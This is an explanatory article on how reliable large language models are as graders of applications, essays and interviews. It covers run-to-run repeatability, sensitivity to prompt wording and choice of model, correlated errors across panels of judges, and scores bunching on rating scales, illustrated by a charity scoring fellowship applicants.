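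Real graders often give nearly everything the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated chatbot answers from 1 to 10. They mostly gave the preferred answers more than 8 and the rejected ones only slightly less, so even small inconsistencies mattered. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models that labelled nearly everything "safe" had high raw agreement but no meaningful reliability. HackerRank's experience rating had the same fault, giving both a principal engineer and an intern 25 out of 25.

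### How well models repeat their own scores

The three main studies of repeated scoring all graded machine-written texts, not people. The first, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), ran three openly available models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to judge whether a summary was faithful to its source article. Another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie.

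| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha across three runs, summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Alpha across three runs, conversations | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on summaries, single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on summaries, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy on summaries, sampling off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most repeatable model, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of conversation pairs. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. A model's repeatability on one attribute is therefore weak evidence of its repeatability on another, so the charity would have to check competence, agency and fit separately.

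Turning sampling off probably does little harm in itself, but it gives up the chance to average over several runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes the scores repeat but worsens their match with human labels. The evidence for the worse match is thin, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with a single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking a majority vote made a larger difference, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

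*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested how consistently five commercial models score answers from a company's internal chatbot. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Each model scored the answers ten times, from 0 to 1, for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores varied most. At temperature 1, Gemini's scores were steady on most questions but switched between 0 and 1 on a few.

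Lowering the temperature to 0 made the OpenAI models' scores more consistent and reduced the variation in Gemini's to zero or nearly zero. It made little difference to the two Claude models, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more. Lau's statement that no model was fully deterministic is therefore hard to reconcile with the Gemini results, but the broader finding that the same setting affects models differently is well supported. Average scores barely changed with temperature.

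Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, but the pairs differed widely. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten, while verdicts on some others were split almost evenly. Some of this variation came from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs, rather than from models judging identical input differently. Both models' choices depended on the order for most pairs.

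The models also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen good answers, which averaged more than 9 out of 10. Because these answers differed so little, the correlations were probably lower than they would have been for a more varied set with the same amount of random error.

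Newer models can give much more consistent scores on some tasks. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash checked conversations from the education site Khan Academy against set criteria. At temperature 1, their agreement with themselves, measured by kappa, was 0.89 to 0.97. Their agreement with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75, so many of the scores they repeated differed from the human raters' scores.

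In *ListQA* (2026), where a model checked lists of facts, 86% to 90% of the answers got the same score in all five runs, and the overall average moved by less than 0.002. That is reassuring for a developer comparing AI systems over 9,045 answers. But an applicant depends on the score of a single application, and 10% to 14% of the answers got a different score at least once.

There is less evidence on rating people. An audit of nine models that scored interviews found repeatability ranging from 0.16 to 0.85, which is too wide to assume a figure without measuring it.

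### The margin of error around one score

Reliability describes a whole group of applicants. For one person's score, the more useful figure is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the average that the person would get over many repetitions:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the charity's competence scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.70. The standard error is then 1.2 × √0.30, or about 0.66 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors, or roughly 1.3 points, of the person's long-run average. The fellowship applicant's 7 is therefore compatible with a long-run average from about 5.7 to 8.3.

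Suppose another applicant scored 6, one point lower. Both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference between them is 0.66 × √2, or about 0.93, which is nearly as large as the gap itself. If the applicants' long-run averages also follow a bell curve, there is about an 18% chance that the applicant who scored 6 would have the higher average over many runs. Error alone would produce a gap of 1.8 points or more only about 5% of the time.

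Yagubyan measured a similar figure directly by scoring the same answers repeatedly. Scores for one answer typically varied by 0.60 points on the ten-point scale, or a margin of about 1.2. That is much more than the average difference between competing answers, which was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

The formula assumes that the error is equally large for everyone. Yagubyan's comparisons suggest that it often isn't, since some were perfectly stable and others were close to random. An applicant whose statement clearly earns a 4 may get a 4 every time, while one whose statement can be read two ways may alternate between 6 and 8. If the charity scores each statement several times, it can see which applicants' scores vary.

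The standard error also includes only the kinds of error that went into the reliability figure. If the 0.70 came from repeated runs of one model, the margin of 1.3 allows only for chance variation between runs.

### What averaging can remove

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average. If one run has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* runs has

reliability of the mean = *k* · *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

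If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the mean of five runs has a reliability of about 0.83, and the mean of nine has a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of the mean is divided by the square root of the number of runs, so averaging five runs would cut the charity's standard error from 0.66 to about 0.29 and the margin from 1.3 points to about 0.6.

Scoring forty applicants five times each takes 200 calls, which would cost about $4 at the price Purdue paid for its 1,200 statements.

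A pass-or-fail decision can need far more runs than an average score. Yagubyan calculated how many verdicts are needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts on average to reach 95%. The 15 pairs with the least stable verdicts needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

Close cases take many more runs to settle. If 80% of runs would pass an applicant, a majority of seven runs will pass her about 97% of the time. If only 55% would pass her, it takes about 270 runs for the majority to pass her 95% of the time. The charity could guess from the first ten runs that she is borderline, so having a person read her statement is a better use of effort than doing hundreds more.

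The Spearman–Brown formula works because random errors in opposite directions cancel out when runs are averaged. Errors that every run shares remain. Suppose that competence contributes 1.0 to the variance of the scores, fluent writing contributes 0.5 and random variation between runs another 0.5. Two runs of this grader correlate at 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.75, and two averages of five runs each correlate at 0.94. But competence accounts for only 1.0 of the 1.6 variance in those averages, or 63%, and averaging more runs cannot raise that share above 67%.

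*LLM Judges as Raters* states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". In its essay audit, each model's overall severity changed by less than 1% of the scale between temperatures 0 and 0.7. Neither repeating the scoring nor lowering the temperature would have made a harsh model less harsh.

Using several models can cancel some errors peculiar to one of them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for German public administration, scores varied two to four times as much between models as between runs of the same model. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting does not always correct errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If every model on a panel favours polished prose, for example, their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

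### Whether people are more consistent

People who rate applications are inconsistent too, so an LLM grader doesn't have to be perfect to improve on them. Agreement between human raters is often poor. Alpha was only 0.48 for the conversations in *Rating Roulette*. When experts rated summaries, alpha was 0.80 for factual consistency but 0.40 for relevance. The British grant reviewers studied by Thelwall and colleagues also agreed only weakly.

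These numbers measure how well different people agree with one another, so they are a poor standard for judging Qwen3's alpha of 0.56 with itself on the conversations, even though it looks respectable beside them. Two reviewers may disagree every time because one values ambition and the other experience, and each may still repeat their own scores exactly.

In test theory, how well people agree with each other sets a minimum for how consistent they are with themselves. If two raters' random errors are independent, the correlation between their scores cannot be higher than the geometric mean of their repeatabilities. Two people whose scores correlate at 0.6 must therefore have an average repeatability of at least 0.6, and it may be much higher. A model with a repeatability above 0.6 is therefore not necessarily more consistent than they are.

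The direct comparison requires the same person to score the same text twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such data for the benchmarks on which they tested their models, though they note that researchers in essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely collect it. They say future studies should fill this gap, since the data would show how much consistency to reasonably expect from a model.

The charity could collect the data itself by having its staff score twenty old statements again after a few months, without seeing their earlier scores, and running the same twenty through the model twice. The staff will remember some of the statements, which will make them look more consistent than they are, whereas the model has no memory of earlier runs.

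## Whether the score survives a change of wording or model

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to rate the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. All 250 ratings stayed the same when they sent the same prompts again, but only 167 stayed the same when they reworded the instruction without changing its meaning.

An organisation that uses only one prompt cannot tell whether its scores depend on the wording, however many times it runs that prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a model can have a perfect repeatability of 1.000 while its scores still depend on how the prompt is phrased.

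### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, deals with several sources of error at once. The charity would score the same applicants with several prompts and models, running each combination more than once. It could then estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each source. The charity wants to isolate the variance between applicants, which is how much their average scores over all suitable prompts and models would vary.

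A change of prompt or model can shift everyone's scores by the same amount, for example because one model gives higher scores than another. The effect can also depend on which person, prompt and model are combined, which is called an interaction. In a person-by-prompt interaction, a new wording raises some applicants' scores relative to others'. In a person-by-model interaction, a change of model does this. In a prompt-by-model interaction, a new wording shifts scores more on one model than on another. The remaining variation in scores comes from the three-way interaction and chance differences between runs.

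Suppose the charity scores three applicants with "Rate this applicant's competence from 1 to 10" and again with "How competent is this applicant, from 1 to 10?" Each score below is the average of many runs, so random variation between runs has little effect.

| Applicant | Wording 1 | Wording 2, if it only shifted scores | Wording 2, actual | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellowship applicant | 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
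| F | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| G | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Scores under wording 2 are one point lower on average. If that were the only difference, a charity with one place to fill would choose the fellowship applicant under either wording, but a charity with a cut-off of 6 would pass F under wording 1 and reject F under wording 2. In the actual scores, the change of wording also affects applicants differently (an interaction), so under wording 2 F comes first and the fellowship applicant falls below the cut-off. Adding a point to every wording 2 score would remove the average difference, but F would still be ahead.

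A shift cannot change a ranking, so the generalizability coefficient, which measures how well scores rank people, leaves it out. For an average over *P* prompts and *M* models, with *R* runs of each combination, it is

coefficient = V(person) ÷ [V(person) + V(person × prompt)/*P* + V(person × model)/*M* + V(person × prompt × model)/(*P* · *M*) + V(run)/(*P* · *M* · *R*)]

where V stands for variance. A cut-off needs a stricter measure, the index of dependability, which adds V(prompt)/*P*, V(model)/*M* and V(prompt × model)/(*P* · *M*) to the denominator. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of essay scoring, uses both measures.

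In the table, the estimated variances are 0.5 for person, 0.5 for the interaction and 0.33 for the prompt. A score from one wording therefore has a coefficient of 0.50 for ranking and 0.38 for a cut-off. Averaging the two wordings raises these to 0.67 and 0.55. Three people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

The formula also shows whether to spend money on more runs, prompts or models. The charity's competence scores had a reliability of 0.70 across runs, with a total variance of 1.44, of which 0.43 came from the runs. Suppose that the other 1.01 consists of 0.61 from the person, 0.20 from the person-by-prompt interaction and 0.20 from the person-by-model interaction. A single score has a coefficient of only 0.42. Nine runs of the same prompt on the same model raise it to 0.58, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.60. Nine calls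 spread over three prompts and three models raise it to 0.77. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which applies a similar formula to brand recommendations by chatbots, notes that a single reliability figure does not show whether to add runs or models.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, using three models that judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Using three prompts and three models would cut the standard error of the average rating by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one model. Using five prompts, three models and eight runs of each would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Differences in the models' overall severity made up 44% of the error variance. Wording on its own made up less than 0.5%, but the interaction between prompt and model added 12%.

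Messing's percentages apply to the average over all 141 replies, where the oddities of individual replies partly cancel out. An applicant has only her own score, so interactions matter more for her.

### Prompts that ask for the same thing

*JudgeSense* tested 25 models on 880 texts. Each model judged each text twice under each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The repeats let Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a model's disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across wordings.

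Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence ratings and by 3 to 6 percentage points for the three tasks with only two possible answers. Much of this gap comes from the number of ratings on the coherence scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7 percentage points. Most of the changed ratings moved by one step. The charity's ten-point scale leaves even more room for such changes, though the study did not test a scale of that length.

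Percentage agreement doesn't distinguish a wording that changes every rating by the same amount from one that affects some people's ratings more than others'. A new wording that lowered every rating by one point would reduce agreement to zero but leave the ranking intact. Also, nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the loss of agreement may reflect small differences in meaning.

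The loss on coherence ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3 8B, even among models that repeated their own ratings at least 90% of the time. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which tested three models from one company, concluded that the task matters more than the choice of model. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that claim after testing 25 models, which still include none from OpenAI. They also mention Yagubyan's study of two models from one provider, in which equivalent wordings changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

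*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats each wording of a prompt like an exam question. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a hidden quality for each text and how sharply each wording distinguishes better texts from worse ones. The researchers added typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompts of seven models that rated texts and images. They calculated reliability, which should be above 0.70, and how much precision varied between wordings, which should be below 0.10.

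Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of images had a reliability of 0.92 to 0.94, but its variation between wordings was at least 1.0, ten times the limit. A high reliability figure is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The variation measure can also miss an effect of wording, since a wording that lowered every score by a point would leave it almost unchanged.

Choi and colleagues recommend detailed instructions to steady the scores. When GPT-4o rated how natural a chatbot's conversation sounded, a detailed prompt reduced the variation in its scores from 0.28 to 0.10, and having it reason first as well reduced the variation to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, the same two changes raised the variation from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47. Detailed instructions are a sensible starting point, but an organisation has to test them on its own model.

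Changing the order of the material in a prompt can also change a model's judgment. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two chatbot replies, about 541,000 times in all, and swapped the replies to see whether position mattered. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992, yet it chose the reply in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. With the replies swapped, a model unaffected by position would do so 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favored one position about 62% of the time.

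Of the 16 models given both tests, only these two had both a retest reliability above 0.95 and a bias of more than 10 percentage points. The charity avoids the problem by sending each statement in a separate call. If it put ten statements in one prompt, it would have to shuffle them to check whether order affected the scores.

### Prompts that ask for something different

Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, had Claude, GPT and Gemini score real, anonymised résumés out of 100 for a product manager's job. The models first saw only the job description, and then also saw a description of the employer, which was either a multinational with fixed procedures or a small start-up. In one test the models scored ten copies of a single résumé, and in another they scored ten different résumés.

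| Average score | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One résumé, job description only | 69.4 | 50.5 | 72.8 |
| One résumé, multinational | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| One résumé, start-up | 73.3 | 77.8 | 73.6 |
| Ten résumés, job description only | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Ten résumés, multinational | 67.5 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| Ten résumés, start-up | 61.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Ten résumés, shortened job description | 65.6 | 82.9 | 72.0 |

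The same person can be a better fit for a start-up than for a multinational, so some of these changes may be correct. But GPT's score for the single résumé rose by about 26 points with either employer's description, although the two descriptions are nearly opposite. With ten different résumés, the multinational's description lowered GPT's average score by 6 points, and removing detail from the job description raised it by 19. If an employer set a cut-off of 70 with one prompt and then edited the job advertisement, a very different number of people could pass.

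Three experienced recruiters, given only the job description, scored the single résumé at averages of 42.5, 60.0 and 62.5. GPT's 50.5 was lower than two of these averages, although Varshney and Ganuthula describe the recruiters as consistently stricter than the models. The recruiters' averages spanned 20 points, almost as wide a range as the models'.

The study is better evidence that large changes happen than of their exact size. All ten scores came from one chat, so the scores for ten copies of a résumé were not independent. Some published significance levels do not match their test statistics, and one recruiter gave every candidate zero in some later rounds.

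Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, scored texts but varied the prompt more systematically. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of arriving at a mark. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities with every prompt.

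The level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between prompts for Gemini but had no clear effect for GPT or Claude. The method of arriving at a mark explained 35% of the differences for GPT and 32% for Claude, and information about the spread of marks explained another 24% for Claude. These percentages are very uncertain because each model was tested with only 27 prompts, but the results don't support using the same prompt design for all models.

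At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks and the worst had one of 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0, which is lower than that of the worst combination. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays they measured the error on, which exaggerates the gap, and the two combinations also used different models. Most of the variation in individual marks came from the essays, while the three prompt features together accounted for between 0.4% and 2% of the variation, depending on the model.

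### A different model

In the variance arithmetic, a change of model works like a change of wording. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models read profiles of 12 imaginary students and rate how likeable and easy to get on with they seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models ranked the students almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.95 between two models' rankings. But the average rating ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 depending on the model, so a cut-off of 4.5 would be harder to reach with some models than with others.

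The models also spread their ratings differently, with standard deviations from 1.10 to 2.41. This difference in spread counts as a person-by-model interaction even when every model ranks people in the same order. Comparing the rankings shows whether a large interaction reflects different orderings or only different spreads.

Mahmud and colleagues then compared 14 of the models with 198 people, using six shorter profiles of employees. The average ratings of the two groups correlated at 0.98. The models rated attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did, and unattractive ones about half a point lower. The models also ranked Priya above Theo, who was less emotionally warm, but people preferred Theo.

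This is a very favourable test for the models. The researchers wrote the profiles to fall into three distinct levels of attractiveness, whereas applicants near a cut-off are usually very similar. The correlation of 0.98 also uses the average rating from about a hundred people per profile. A single person's ratings had a reliability of only about 0.55.

A newer model isn't necessarily a better grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared how accurately four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive versions of the Chinese model MiniMax judged texts. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy on two of the four sets of texts. No other step in size or version made a reliable difference, and consecutive MiniMax versions never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

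Two equally accurate models can make many different decisions. If each judges 85% of pairs correctly but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on 30% of all pairs. A charity that upgrades its model between two rounds could see the same average score and overall quality, yet choose different people than it would have with the old model.

Published rankings of models are little help in choosing a replacement. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on one set of comparisons and twentieth on another.

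### What the remedies remove

Averaging over several wordings reduces the shift and the person-by-prompt interaction. Averaging only makes sense if all the wordings measure the same attribute, so Messing requires them to share the rubric, the answer format and the amount of reasoning. The 27 prompts for the psychology essays would not meet these requirements. The average has its own level of severity, so the charity would also have to reset its cut-off. Three wordings are enough to show whether there is a serious problem, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that they give only an imprecise estimate of its size.

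A panel of models averages out the peculiarities of each one. The models should first be put on a common scale, because in a simple average a model with a standard deviation of 2.4 has about twice the influence of one with 1.1. Even then a panel is worth less than its size suggests, since models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

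effective number of models = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

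Mixing model families reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels in online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Adding a model from a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any single combination. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten models were worth 3.5 independent ones, and found that neither model family nor prompt style fully explained the shared errors.

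Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of texts. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest version's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The generalizability coefficient does not detect errors that all the models share. If every model gives extra points for polished prose, for example, those points count as part of V(person) and make the coefficient higher than it should be.

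In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in primary school mathematics lessons from transcripts. The models agreed with one another more than with trained observers who had watched the lessons. Combining the models, by requiring a unanimous vote or giving more weight to those that did well on teaching benchmarks, made the ratings match pupils' learning gains less well. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so changing either would have left most of it.

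*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that hiring systems could repeatedly shut the same applicants out of opportunities. When models share errors, an applicant whom one employer's model underrates may also be underrated by a different model at another employer.

Fixing the model version keeps scores comparable during a round and from one year to the next, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The model's scoring stays just as harsh, and it underrates the same applicants. Fixing the version is also harder than it sounds, because providers sometimes change the models they host without telling customers, as Norman and colleagues note. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the names "Sonnet" and "Opus" in one agent program, software that lets a model carry out tasks, referred to later models than the ones they had tested. An organisation should therefore record the full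 version number, and the surest way to freeze a model is to run a downloaded copy.

The software around the model has to stay the same too. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but only 68.4% when they used the agent software, which sent the texts in batches of fifty.

If the charity has to change models, it can score last year's forty statements several times with both the old model and the new one, then move the cut-off by the average difference between the two sets of scores. If some applicants' new scores are still well above or below their old ones after allowing for that difference, moving the cut-off won't help, and a person should read their statements.

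## What a 7 out of 10 means

Even if every run, wording and model gave the fellowship applicant a 7 for competence, the charity still wouldn't know whether 7 is a good score, because "from 1 to 10" doesn't tie the number to anything outside the model. Calibration does, and the word has three meanings.

| Calibration to | What a 7 means | What the charity needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A human scale | Its staff would also give about 7 | Staff ratings of the same statements |
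| Outcome frequencies | About 70% of people with a 7 succeed | Records of how earlier fellows did |
| Stated confidence | If the model adds that it is 80% sure, scores with that label are right 80% of the time | The stated confidences and a standard for "right" |

A grader can match outcomes, agree with staff, or state well-calibrated confidence without doing the other two. If 70% of fellows finish the fellowship, a grader that gives everyone a 7 matches the overall completion rate, although staff may give the same people anything from 3 to 9. A grader that copies the staff's scores exactly doesn't predict who will finish if people with a 5 finish as often as people with a 9. A grader that always states 40% confidence and agrees with the staff 40% of the time has well-calibrated confidence, but most of its scores are wrong.

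The models that Lira and colleagues trained produce estimated likelihoods, but a prompted grader does not, so its 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of anything. The charity could count how many past fellows succeeded at each score, but with so few fellows the rates would be very imprecise. If seven of ten fellows with an 8 succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a grader's confidence: asking the model, checking whether repeated runs agree, and reading the probabilities of its "yes" and "no" tokens. Asking the model gave the best calibration and took less computation than repeated runs. However, the confidence values clustered near the top of the scale, which makes it harder to pick out the doubtful cases. Ratings of agency also have no answer key, so "right" can only mean agreement with the people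 the charity has chosen as its standard.

### An audit of interview scoring

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, an audit published in July 2026, examined how LLMs use a hiring scale. It used ten common interview questions, such as how the candidate dealt with a conflict, each with one sample answer from a popular collection on GitHub. The prompt told the model that it was an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon, hiring a mid-level or senior software engineer. The model had to write about 200 words of feedback and then choose one of five ratings.

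Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 4,600 ratings. The audit covered 141 of the 540 possible combinations of question, company, level and model, and ran each one 10 to 50 times at a temperature of 0 or the lowest available.

| | No Hire | Leaning No Hire | Leaning Hire | Hire | Strong Hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 0% | 14.0% | 77.2% | 8.4% | 0.43% |

To summarise this table in one number, the audit used entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread:

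H = −Σ *p* · ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of each rating and ln is the natural logarithm. An unused rating adds nothing, and the four used ratings add 0.2753, 0.1998, 0.2081 and 0.0234, so H is about 0.707. If a grader used *k* ratings equally often, H would be ln *k*, so raising *e* to the power H gives the effective number of categories, which here is *e*^0.707, or about 2.03. Five equally common ratings would give 5, and a grader that always gave the same rating would give 1.

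The audit concludes that the five-point scale works like a two-point scale, which if anything overstates the number of categories in effective use. Two ratings drawn at random would match 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were two equally common ratings. A count based on that probability (1 ÷ 0.62) gives 1.6 categories.

Repeatability, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. Three of the nine models exceeded 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. In most of GPT-5.4-mini's repeated tests, every run gave the same rating, but its correlation was only 0.34 because it gave nearly all the answers about the same rating.

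Agreement between models was also weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the answers less similarly (a correlation of 0.31) than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.87). According to the audit, an upgrade within one brand can therefore change candidates' rankings more than a switch of supplier. But this conclusion is based on one pair of models, while two Gemini models correlated at 0.94 and two Claude models at 0.89. With only ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

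The models also differed in severity. On a scale where "Leaning Hire" counted as 3, the most expensive models gave an average rating of 2.67 and the cheapest gave 2.98. GPT-5.4-pro rated the answer about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated it "Leaning Hire" every time.

### What ten sample answers can show

The number of effective categories depends on the texts as well as the grader. Ten polished answers from one collection may be about equally good, and then even a perfect grader would give most of them the same rating. The audit included no deliberately bad answers, so the absence of "No Hire" is not surprising. The pooled shares also mostly reflect the cheaper models, because several of those ran 50 times per combination while the expensive ones ran ten times.

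None of the ten answers averaged a "Hire". The audit presents this as a gap between the models and community opinion, because more than 8,000 GitHub users had starred the whole collection. But it had no human ratings of the individual answers, so it cannot show whether the expensive models are too harsh or the cheap ones too lenient.

The finding about question types is the weakest, because each question had its own answer. According to the audit, the same answer can move by two grades, from "Leaning No Hire" to "Hire", depending on the question. But eight of eleven models (nine elsewhere in the audit) always gave the lower rating to a reply to "Tell me about yourself", while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always gave the higher one to a different reply, about not knowing an answer. One reply may simply have been better. Testing the effect of the question would require several answers of different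 quality to each question, rated by people as well as models.

The results on repeatability and severity hold up better, because they compare ratings of the same text.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) offers clearer evidence of a collapsed scale, from essays for the Thai bar exam. On the answers that several graders marked, all fifteen of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, although the scale allowed half points. Another grader used scores from 4 to 10. Haiku's average over all 150 scores was 5.03, a score it almost never gave. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so a sensible explanation is no evidence that the score beside it makes fine distinctions.

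### Why scores bunch together

Models overuse familiar numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 of its own answers to benchmark questions, changing only the range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 79% of the answers the maximum. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5%. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the most common score fell from 100 to 80.

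The test shows that the number itself affects which score a model gives, though no charity would use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped. On mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 65% to 3%. On open-ended requests, where no single answer is correct, it fell only from 97% to 72%. Kim and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the models learned from texts in which people mostly write round numbers.

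Scores can also bunch together when software keeps only the most likely score, which hides differences between applicants' score distributions. Averaging several runs recovers some of these differences, but it can't distinguish two applicants if the model produces the same distribution for both. This can happen when the prompt doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7.

LLMs' scores cluster at different points depending on the model and the task, so no general rule can equate, for example, an LLM's 7 with a person's 5. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's scores clustered near the top, while GPT-5.2's scores for the same résumés were lower. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that an LLM was more lenient than human raters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that three LLMs rated hospital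 diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did.

Even the length of the instructions affects the score. In the grant study by Thelwall and colleagues, the best model gave higher average scores in all four funding calls when the task description was long than when it was short. In one call the average rose from 4.41 to 4.82 on the six-point scale.

### How long the scale should be

One possible remedy is a shorter scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items, including summaries, chatbot answers and moral choices, on three scales. The figures below compare the average human score with the average model score.

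| Scale | Agreement (intraclass correlation) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 10 scale gave the best agreement of the three for chatbot answers (0.57, against 0.52 and 0.47), so Li and colleagues go too far in calling it consistently the weakest choice. The differences are small, and if long scales were the problem, 0 to 100 should have done worst. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than how many scores were available. It didn't test whole-number ratings of people.

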